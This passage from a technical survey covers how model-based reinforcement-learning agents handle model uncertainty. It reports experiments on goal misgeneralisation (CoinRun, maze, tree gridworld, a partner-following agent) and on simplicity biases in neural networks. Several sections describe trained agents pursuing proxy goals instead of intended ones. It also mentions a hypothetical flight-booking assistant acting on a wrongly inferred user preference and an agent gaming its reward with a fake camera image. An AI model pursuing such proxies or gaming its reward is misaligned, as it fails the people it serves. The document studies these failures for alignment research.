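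These penalties are a practical method related to planning for the worst plausible model, and they have the same main drawback: the agent may never discover something better. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two levers. The dataset contains pulls of only the first, which gives a reward half the time. The networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second lever as for the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the first lever. An agent that averages over the networks tries the second briefly and then keeps pulling whichever is better. It gets slightly less reward than the penalised agent if the second lever is worse, and considerably more if it is better. As with the corridor whose door stays open, this works because a bad trial does little harm.

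### Averaging with long rollouts

Ni and colleagues built an agent, NEUBAY, that maximises expected reward over an equally weighted ensemble, without the penalty. It is closer to the averaging agent than the other systems described here are. Its policy remembers what has happened, so it can adapt when one network's predictions fit that experience better than another's. On 33 datasets from two benchmark collections, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it achieved the best known results on seven. It did best on datasets that contained mostly poor behaviour.

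NEUBAY often imagines 64 to 512 steps ahead, which seems dangerous given what the safe horizon says about model errors. But the safe horizon concerns how far ahead the agent values rewards, while the length of a rollout determines which part of the agent estimates them. After $H$ imagined steps (here simply the length of the rollout), the agent uses a learned value function to estimate everything that follows:

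$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q$$

Here $Q$ is the value function's estimate, which may be far too high for actions that are not in the data. If it is too high by 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error adds about 9.5 to the total after 5 imagined steps, about 5.3 after 64, and only about 0.06 after 512. Short rollouts accumulate less error from the world model but rely more on the value function. Ni and colleagues found that their short-rollout versions failed because they severely overestimated values.

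NEUBAY still relies on its ensemble to detect where the model is unreliable, because it ends a rollout when the networks disagree by more than a threshold. The agent also receives the exact rule for which states end an episode with no further reward, so it never has to learn which states are traps. We can therefore infer little from its success about whether averaging would be safe in a world with unknown traps.

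### Repairing the model with human judgement

Designers can try to correct the model in uncertain regions instead of avoiding them. The usual way is to collect more data, but that can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined events looks more realistic. A person who doesn't know how to solve a maze can still see that walking through its walls is impossible.

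The question has to be about realism. In the maze example, someone who judges success might prefer an imagined agent that reaches the goal through a wall, and the training would then reinforce the error. In this method, the world model also serves as a model of the person's judgement. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to a segment $\sigma$, the predicted chance that the person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

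$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

If the model gives the first segment a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.05, it predicts a 0.8 probability that the person will prefer the first. If the person prefers the second, training shifts probability towards the second.

Each answer contains little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed about a million answers to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a model already trained on data and collects answers mostly about states where the three networks in an ensemble disagree. The table gives the percentage of maze transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

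| Maze | Before repair | 1,600 answers, uniform choice of states | 1,600 answers, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 by 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 by 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Asking about states chosen uniformly can make a model less accurate. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers to such questions raised the average error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while RENEW reduced it to 0.0257.

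These are clear improvements in accuracy, but a planner depends on long chains of predictions. If errors in the largest maze were independent, the chance of predicting 20 consecutive transitions correctly would rise from about 8 per cent to 35 per cent. A planner that searches for shortcuts might do worse, because its search would favour routes through imaginary gaps in walls. The safe horizon may not improve at all, because $\delta$ is still 1 if the repaired model assigns probability 1 to even one wrong transition.

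In the experiments, a program that knew the true transition answered the questions instead of a person, so it remains unclear how well the method works with human mistakes. The main results measure prediction error and disagreement, and do not show whether an agent that plans with the repaired model earns more reward. RENEW also does not specify how such an agent would plan. It uses disagreement to choose questions, not to average over models or penalise plans, and it adds no explicit simplicity prior.

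### Dreamer and other recent agents

Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, trains its policy inside a learned model instead of searching for a new plan before each action. Its world model combines a memory of past events with a random variable that represents what is uncertain about the present. One part of the model infers this variable from the latest observation, and another predicts it without that observation. As *DreamTest* (2026) explains, the second part is called the prior, and Dreamer uses it to simulate the future. This prior assigns probabilities to states within one model, so it is different from a simplicity prior, which assigns them to different models.

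A network called the actor chooses actions in these imagined futures, and another called the critic estimates their value. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor learns to increase a mixture of predicted rewards and critic estimates:

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big)$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the next imagined state, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty above) sets how much the actor relies on further imagined rewards. The critic's estimate replaces these rewards after one step when $\lambda = 0$, and after 20 steps on average when $\lambda = 0.95$, if the rollout is long enough. Choosing $\lambda$ involves the same trade-off between model errors and value errors as in NEUBAY. In this basic form, Dreamer is a selecting agent with one learned model, and its objective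 has no penalty for disagreement between models.

Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft inside a video model trained largely on existing recordings. As the policy improves, it may reach states that the recordings rarely show. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. The survey also describes World-VLA-Loop, a system for robots that addresses this problem by feeding the updated policy's behaviour back into the model's training.

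*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes errors that begin when a world model encodes the observation, predicts the next state or renders that state as an image. An encoding error carries through to the later stages, so the final image may look convincing even though the model started from the wrong situation.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) gives an example from Crafter, a survival game. When the real game and the imagined one received the same actions, lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never in the imagined one. A policy that trains without lava has no reason to avoid it. The paper's agent also learns how far to trust each imagined step, and by the sixth step its trust had fallen to 0.16, compared with a typical 0.42 in calm scenes. Low trust is therefore a useful warning, but in ten runs on simpler control tasks,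 dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed only 11 per cent of the prediction error.

The planner's search method also matters. A gradient-based planner calculates which small changes to its actions would most improve the predicted result. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the best ones. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) measured the difference between the planner's objective and the true distance to the goal in a simulator. This gap grew during gradient-based planning because the small changes led the model into states outside its training data. With CEM, the objective and the true distance improved together. The paper's remedy includes further training on adversarial examples, which makes the model easier to search.

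Some planners show little sign of the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. This is evidence against large overestimates on that task, but it does not rule out exploitation in the ranking sense, because the model could predict the chosen policy's reward accurately and still underestimate the reward of a better policy.

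On a real robot, mistakes can also break hardware. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robotic hand with 16 joints while an operator stood ready to take control with a foot pedal. Their system, WHIRL, predicts only one step ahead and scores an action by

$$\hat r - \alpha_d \hat d - \alpha_i \hat p - \alpha_u u$$

where $\hat d$ is the predicted chance that the episode ends, $\hat p$ the predicted chance that the operator takes over, and $u$ the disagreement in an ensemble. The $\alpha$ terms set the strength of the penalties. High disagreement also reduces the influence of the model's predictions on training. WHIRL is thus a penalising agent, and it has no explicit simplicity prior.

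In tests without human help, WHIRL picked up a cube in all 30 attempts, compared with 25 for a similar agent without a world model. In a longer task with a drawer, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 12. It did better on all five tasks, but each result comes from one training run and one operator. The two agents also differ by the entire world model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the disagreement penalty.

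### Learned models with an explicit preference for simplicity

Few of these systems reward short descriptions directly. One that does is the learner in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), which explains what it observes with a short program made of learned operations. It chooses the program length $k$ that minimises

$$\lambda^k\, \ell_k$$

where $\ell_k$ is the error after $k$ operations and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. With $\lambda = 1.1$, an extra operation has to reduce the error by more than 9 per cent to be worthwhile. Minimum description length inspired this rule, but the rule multiplies the error by a penalty instead of adding two code lengths in bits. It also concerns how the learner explains observations, so it provides no evidence about how an agent would act on the explanation.

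Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested a preference for simplicity in agents that do act. The agents, language models that write and run code, played 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover each game's rules and goal. One version of the agent kept a description of the game in words. A second also had to write a program that simulated the game. A third was regularly prompted to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth also had to check that its program reproduced every past observation exactly.

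Each of these agents keeps one main hypothesis about the game, so it resembles a selecting agent. Rodionov calls the simplification prompts a practical substitute for minimum description length, since the agents do not calculate code length. He tested the four versions with two language models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The simplification prompts improved the score in all but the weakest of the four settings. The version with exact checks scored highest in all four, sometimes narrowly, but its advantage may come partly from the templates and checking programs it received. Each setting had only one run per game.

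The exact check eliminates programs that conflict with past observations, but as Rodionov points out, a match does not show that the program will be right in a new situation. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had earlier found agents that completed an early level without learning a rule that worked in later ones. A simpler program might transfer better, or it might leave out an exception that did not appear in the first level. Rodionov's scores measure how efficiently the agents finished the games and do not distinguish between these possibilities.

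A stronger language model needed less of this structure. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version that only had to keep a description in words completed every public level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. But the games are older than the model, and Rodionov did not test it on the benchmark's hidden games.

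## Experiments on goal misgeneralisation in trained agents

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation date from 2022. Unlike Dreamer, most of the agents involved had no world model.

### CoinRun and its companion tasks

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that can generate endless new levels. Their agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In each task, something in the training levels coincided with the reward but no longer did so in the test levels.

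| Task | Source of reward | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reaching a coin | coin always at the right-hand end | coin in a random place | runs to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
| Maze I | reaching a piece of cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | goes to the corner |
| Maze II | reaching a yellow line | one yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | goes to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
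| Keys and Chests | opening chests, each of which uses up a key | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate alone is weak evidence that it is seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent with a script that only moved or jumped to the right. Over 50,000 test levels, the agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time and the script 55.50 per cent. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

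In CoinRun, the agent ran past the coin far less often when 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. Maze I required more variety in training. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

An agent like this may not have a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a similar network in 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three features of the maze predicted its choice 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after controlling for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese appearing nearby triggered the pursuit.

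In Keys and Chests, the agent had no use for half the keys, and collecting them delayed its reward. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in a corner of the screen that show the keys it already had.

#### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm. The agents' network had two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values, as in Dreamer. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

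The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, because the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

A planner that relies on a learned value function for distant rewards would presumably stop at the wall if it scored its predicted futures with this critic. The same training could therefore produce different goals depending on which part of the agent chooses the action.

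### A bad partner and a felled forest

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that changes every episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order and may vanish partway through, so the agent learns to follow the partner and remember the order.

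At test time, the partner stayed for the whole episode and always took a wrong order. The agent followed the partner anyway, kept collecting penalties, and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

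Another team had built this agent for a different purpose, so nobody designed the training to produce the failure. But the training included an extra objective, predicting the partner's relative position, which may have made following the partner unusually easy to learn.

The tree gridworld experiment shows how an agent's goal can change during training. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, in a world with room for ten trees. New trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, and the world never resets.

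At first the agent acted randomly and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose, but it then chopped down the last trees too, leaving most copies of the world bare and earning almost nothing for a long time. Later it learned to spare the last three trees. By the end it chopped readily when there were seven or more trees and left them alone otherwise. In a version where no tree could grow back on bare ground, the agent still chopped down the last tree and could never recover.

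Shah and colleagues ran a single policy in 256 copies of the world at once, so the copies together make up one training run. They plot one run and report the same pattern with other random seeds, the numbers that set the random elements of training.

### Varied training and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to break the coincidence during training. In their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The paper on the partner-following agent similarly suggests training with a wider range of partners. But designers have to know which coincidence to break, and a real task may have thousands of features that never vary in training.

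#### Keeping two explanations of the reward

Armstrong and colleagues let an agent observe the test levels before committing to a goal. It recorded images from the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels, without receiving any reward. The ACE algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

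An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates got the coin in 65.42 per cent of test levels. In another version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct one. After training on that candidate for 100,000 more steps, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, about 16 percentage points more than the script.

The version without human help averages over two reward hypotheses instead of a full set of world models. The comparison with the standard agent favours the ACE agents, however, because only they had seen test levels. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at exactly the two reward hypotheses that matter in CoinRun.

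#### Levels chosen by an adversary

A training method could also look for revealing levels itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first explains why ordinary training can miss them. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99.5 per cent of levels. A policy that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.005 on average. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best average reward, it may well stop with this policy, which could fail completely in a world where the cheese is always elsewhere. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, and does not predict which policy training will find.

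Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, which is the most reward that the agent forgoes in any level. The agent trains on levels that an adversary picks for high regret. If the agent always ran to the corner, the adversary would choose levels with the cheese somewhere else. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum is therefore within 0.01 of optimal in every mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen.

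The experiments varied the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels pursued the proxy until this share reached about 10 per cent in a corner maze and in a version of Keys and Chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough for them to pursue the true goal. Agents trained with any of the adversarial methods generalised correctly in the corner maze at 1 per cent. The strongest adversary edited existing levels and was given the best possible reward in each. Agents trained with it generalised correctly in all three tasks, even when the share was as low as one level in 100,000.

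Without that exact knowledge, the adversary has to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level as its estimate. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was so poor that the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. If none of the original levels were distinguishing, the method worked only when the edits could create distinguishing levels.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. It would not help in the case of the box and the camera, because an adversary that calculated regret from the rewards received would measure no regret for an agent that held up the sheet of paper.

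### Do agents learn the simpler goal?

One argument for expecting simple goals is that a goal which needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more parameter settings produce that goal and training is more likely to find one of them. Armstrong and colleagues assert that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data. Langosco and colleagues more cautiously expect proxies to be easier to learn, because they either use simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

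The experiments seem to fit a simplicity prior, but they do not isolate its effect. "Run to the right" seems simpler than "find the coin wherever it is", and the agent learned "chop every tree" before the rule that depends on how many trees are left. The studies did not measure the description length of these goals, however, and in each case the goal that seems simpler had some other advantage too.

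#### How often the evidence appears

A learner with no preference for simple goals could have made the same mistake in each of these experiments. In CoinRun, moving right is useful throughout a level, while the coin matters only at the end. In the task with keys and chests, collecting keys brings an agent closer to a reward long before it opens a chest. The agent in the tree gridworld had hardly ever seen a world with few trees before it became skilful, so chopping better had always increased its reward.

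The monster gridworld of Shah and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. The agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, it kept collecting unnecessary shields in longer episodes, once most of the monsters were gone. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so training barely distinguished "collect shields while there are monsters" from the simpler "always collect shields". The agents trained on these short episodes behaved in a way that fell somewhere between the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

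The corner maze allows a rough comparison with minimum description length. At 10 bits per exception, as in the earlier example, 100 exceptions would justify an extra clause of 1,000 bits, whatever their share of the data. Yet ordinary training still led to misgeneralisation when 1 per cent of levels were exceptions, which would be about 100 exceptions in even 10,000 levels. Either "find the cheese" takes far more bits to encode in the network, or training does not weight evidence as this code does. A simpler explanation, suggested by the result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is that correcting a rare mistake adds little to average reward.

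#### What the network can see

In Maze II, agents seem to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Shrinking the picture before the agent saw it made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. This doesn't fully explain the preference, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line in a simplified maze where both were visible.

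The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents chose the line, but others that differed only in their random seed still chose the gem. Yellow is stored as a mixture of red and green in separate channels, and an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. In a version with black backgrounds, agents' preferences between a green line and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape thus came from an arbitrary choice of channel.

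Different random seeds also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing only a handful of agents could easily miss such a case.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then chose between two objects in new mazes. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though the strength of the effect varied, with crosses the strongest and black the weakest. Both teams used PPO and convolutional networks, so the difference probably comes more from how the mazes and objects looked than from whether colour is simpler than shape in general.

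The actor and the critic learned different proxies, even though they learned from the same games and shared most of their network. A single ranking of goals by simplicity cannot explain this difference. Moving right might be simple for the part that outputs actions, and reaching the wall might be simple for the part that outputs values, but then simplicity depends on the part of the network as well as on the goal. The claim that networks learn simple goals explains nothing if researchers work out which goals are simple for a network only after seeing what it learned.

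#### What the network learned first

Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then on another. In total they compared 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. The choices were fairly consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

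Values from the first stage persisted after the second. If both goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the new feature of the second goal gained less value than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole is worth a fixed amount $V^*$. In its simplest form, where features do not interfere with each other, feature $i$ gains

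$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,(V^* - V)$$

Here $V$ is the goal's value before training, $s_i$ is how salient feature $i$ is to the network, and the sum covers the goal's features.

Suppose $V^*$ is 5, shapes have a salience of 2 and colours a salience of 1. An agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. Offered a blue cross and a red ring, it picks the cross about 95 per cent of the time. If it then trains on a black cross, that goal already has a value of 4, so training adds only the remaining 1, raising "cross" to 4.8 and "black" to 0.2. An agent that trained on the black cross from the start would have given "black" a value of 1.

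Salience plays much the same role as a prior, but Brown and Young estimated it from behaviour rather than from description length. They also found that a version of the model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order probably has a small effect overall. They trained each agent with only one random seed, which makes individual cases uncertain given how much seeds mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

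#### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Research on networks that learn from labelled examples has gone further in separating these causes. Lampinen and colleagues, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), trained networks to compute several features of the same input. Even after a network had learned them all, its internal representations were biased by how complex each feature was, how common it was and when the network learned it. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that learning the harder feature first narrows the gap between an easy and a hard feature but does not close it. Complexity may therefore have some effect of its own, though these results concern networks' representations rather than agents' goals.

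A similar experiment on goals would use two rules that always agree in training, such as "go to the blue object" and "go to the object whose shape matches the sign on the wall". The researchers would choose a language for describing goals in advance, to establish which rule has the shorter description. They would then vary four things independently: the difference in length, how clearly each cue shows up in the picture, which rule the agent learns first, and how often each cue appears. Two settings for each would give 16 conditions. In the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, one training run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so 100 seeds per condition would take just under 1,100 hours of processor time.

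Researchers could also add levels in which the correct rule and the shorter rule disagree, and count how many it takes to change the agent's behaviour. If description length determines which rule the agent learns, this number should grow in proportion to the extra length of the correct rule, however clear the cues are. If perception determines it, making the correct cue brighter should reduce the number even when the length of each rule is unchanged.

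### From trained policies to planning agents

The agents in these experiments have no explicit set of world models and no stated prior, so researchers cannot directly compare the posterior weights of "coin" and "end of the level". The closest substitute is the share of random seeds that lead to each goal, but that share also depends on how the training algorithm searches. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the experiments do not show how common it is.

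Researchers could run similar tests on agents that plan, such as MuZero, which learns to predict future rewards, values and actions, and searches through these predictions before each move. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) examines only how well MuZero's capabilities generalise. Researchers could train MuZero on CoinRun with the coin always at the end, then check whether it predicts a reward for touching a coin in the middle of a level. They could also improve its predictions about movement without changing the reward data, to test Ngo and colleagues' warning that a better transition model may make goal misgeneralisation worse.

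Checking plans for feasibility solves only part of the problem. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and plan how to reach them, and argues that an evaluator that rejects infeasible targets reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralisation. But the corner of the maze is reachable, so an evaluator that checks only feasibility would accept it as a target.

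A wrong goal is easier to spot in a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, and its case study uses a world where the goal was always in the top right corner. A reader can inspect such a tree to see whether it depends on where the goal actually is. A planner's explicit reward model might allow a similar check if it is simple enough to read.

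Shah and colleagues give one hypothetical example that is closer to the theory. An assistant learns to book flights by searching for a reward function that explains the past choices of its user, Alice. She has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her true reward function subtracts 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for each stop and 3 for a night flight. Another function fits both choices equally well but adds 1 for each unit of cost and 2 for a night flight.

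Suppose Alice can now choose between a non-stop day flight that costs 3 and a non-stop night flight that costs 9. Her own reward function scores them −3 and −12, while the wrong one scores them 3 and 11. An assistant that selects the wrong function books the night flight. One that averages the two functions with equal weights scores the flights 0 and −0.5, and books the day flight. But Alice's choices do not reveal the scale of her reward function. If we double all the wrong function's scores, it still fits her choices just as well, but the averages become 1.5 and 5, so the averaging assistant books the night flight too.

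## Evidence from neural networks and language-model agents

The theoretical agents weight each model by its description length, but neural networks store no such weighting. The standard way to train them is gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters to gradually reduce its error on the training data, without computing description lengths. The theory could still describe the result if networks trained this way tend to compute simple functions and if capable agents develop something like a world model even when nobody built one into them. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on small systems.

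### How strongly networks favour simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured neural networks' preference for simplicity on a very small problem. The network takes seven bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. They set the network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of samples that gave a function $f$ estimates its prior probability $P(f)$, before the network has seen any data.

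They measured the complexity of each row by Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding patterns that repeat. If $K(f)$ is this complexity, the prior obeys

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. In a standard network it falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, the same form as the simplicity prior of the theoretical agents. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had already found that every function with a high probability in a similar network had a low complexity. But they could not vary the bias much, so some other property of the network might have explained why it generalised well.

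Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this simplicity bias. In networks with tanh activation functions, the bias weakens as the random starting parameters become more spread out. They compared a network with a spread of 1 to a network with a spread of 8, and trained both on half of the 128 inputs. In the network with the larger spread, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable before training than the average function, but it did much worse on the other half of the inputs whenever the true function was simple. Both networks did badly when the true function was very complex.

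Even a simplicity bias this large can be too weak, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as about $2^K$, so if each has probability $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the prior instead falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total for each level grows as $2^{0.1K}$, and the functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as probable as those of complexity 20. A learner with this prior usually finds a complicated function that fits the data but is wrong elsewhere.

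About $2^{64}$ functions fit any 64 training examples. In 1,000 training runs, the strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the true one, while the weakly biased network typically learned a more complex one. Learning too simple a function resembles the lamp model's mistake, because the network drops a distinction that the data did not require it to make.

#### One training run as one draw

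Mingard and colleagues also multiplied the measured prior by the probability that a function of each complexity would fit the training data, to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. This Bayesian prediction matched the main pattern in networks trained by a variant of gradient descent. They cite an earlier comparison in which the probability that training reaches a given function was close to the Bayesian posterior for many datasets and types of network.

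If this holds more widely, a training run is roughly a single random draw from the posterior. An agent that plans with one trained network uses a single model, as a selecting agent does, but the model is drawn at random, as in a sampling agent that draws only once. Suppose only two functions fit the data, and the intended one is ten bits more complex than the proxy. About one training run in 1,000 would find the intended function, and the rest would find the proxy. If a team trained five agents, all five would probably learn the proxy, and the team might wrongly conclude from their agreement that the data had ruled out any other function.

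The larger experiments give less direct evidence, because the systems were too big for the Bayesian calculation. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), networks with more spread-out starting parameters again generalised worse. On MNIST, randomly initialised networks with a larger spread also computed more complex functions, by a measure that estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces on top of the simplicity bias.

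### Where the preference comes from

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and simple functions have the most settings. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) formalise this in a theorem about guess and check, a procedure that redraws all the parameters at random until the network fits every training example.

A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,100 weights. If each weight has one of 16 possible values, or 4 bits, the network has 4,400 bits of parameters. Suppose a network with 3 hidden units can compute the true function. The large network computes the same function if 3 of its units copy the small network and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes the 30 weights that lead into the 3 units and all 100 outgoing weights, which is only 520 of the 4,400 bits. The other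 970 weights can take any value, because the units they lead into don't affect the output. Randomly drawn weights therefore compute the true function with a probability of at least $2^{-520}$. If the true function needed 6 hidden units, this lower bound would be $2^{-640}$.

These exponents act like description lengths. If $\tilde p$ is the probability of hitting the true function, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guess and check has an error rate below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of training examples exceeds

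$$\frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3 \ln (2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

About 7,400 examples are enough in the 3-unit case when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. A calculation that counted all 4,400 bits would give about 61,000.

The theorem covers guess and check, which nobody uses to train a network of realistic size, though Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments in which it generalised about as well as gradient descent. The error rate is a more serious limit for our purposes, because it counts only mistakes on new examples from the same source as the training data. If the lamp hangs above the shelf in all of those examples, a network that has learned the lamp instead of the shelf has an error rate of zero.

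#### When more of the same data strengthens the preference

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures a solution's simplicity by the volume of nearby parameter settings that have almost the same error. As the allowed error $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient, so a solution with a low coefficient has many such settings around it. Levine (2026) gives small examples in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that he drafted with the help of AI systems. If a model has one parameter $w$ and its error is $w^2$, the settings with error below $\epsilon$ fill an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. Each extra parameter ordinarily adds 1/2, but a model with two parameters and an error of $a^2b^2$ also has a coefficient of 1/2, because either parameter can vary freely while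 the other is zero.

After $n$ examples, the posterior weight of the region around a solution that fits perfectly is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the solution's learning coefficient. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 for the lamp solution and 12 for the shelf solution. The ratio of the lamp solution's weight to the shelf solution's then grows roughly as $n^2$, so it is about a hundred times larger after 10,000 ordinary deliveries than after 1,000.

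This only appears to conflict with the rule that equally good models keep the same ratio of weights, which still holds for any two parameter settings that make identical predictions. But most settings near a solution fit only approximately, and further data removes them faster around the solution that has less room around it. More training in the same corridor may therefore do harm.

This result holds exactly for Bayesian learning, but Levine says it is an open question whether gradient descent behaves the same way. He also warns that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one.

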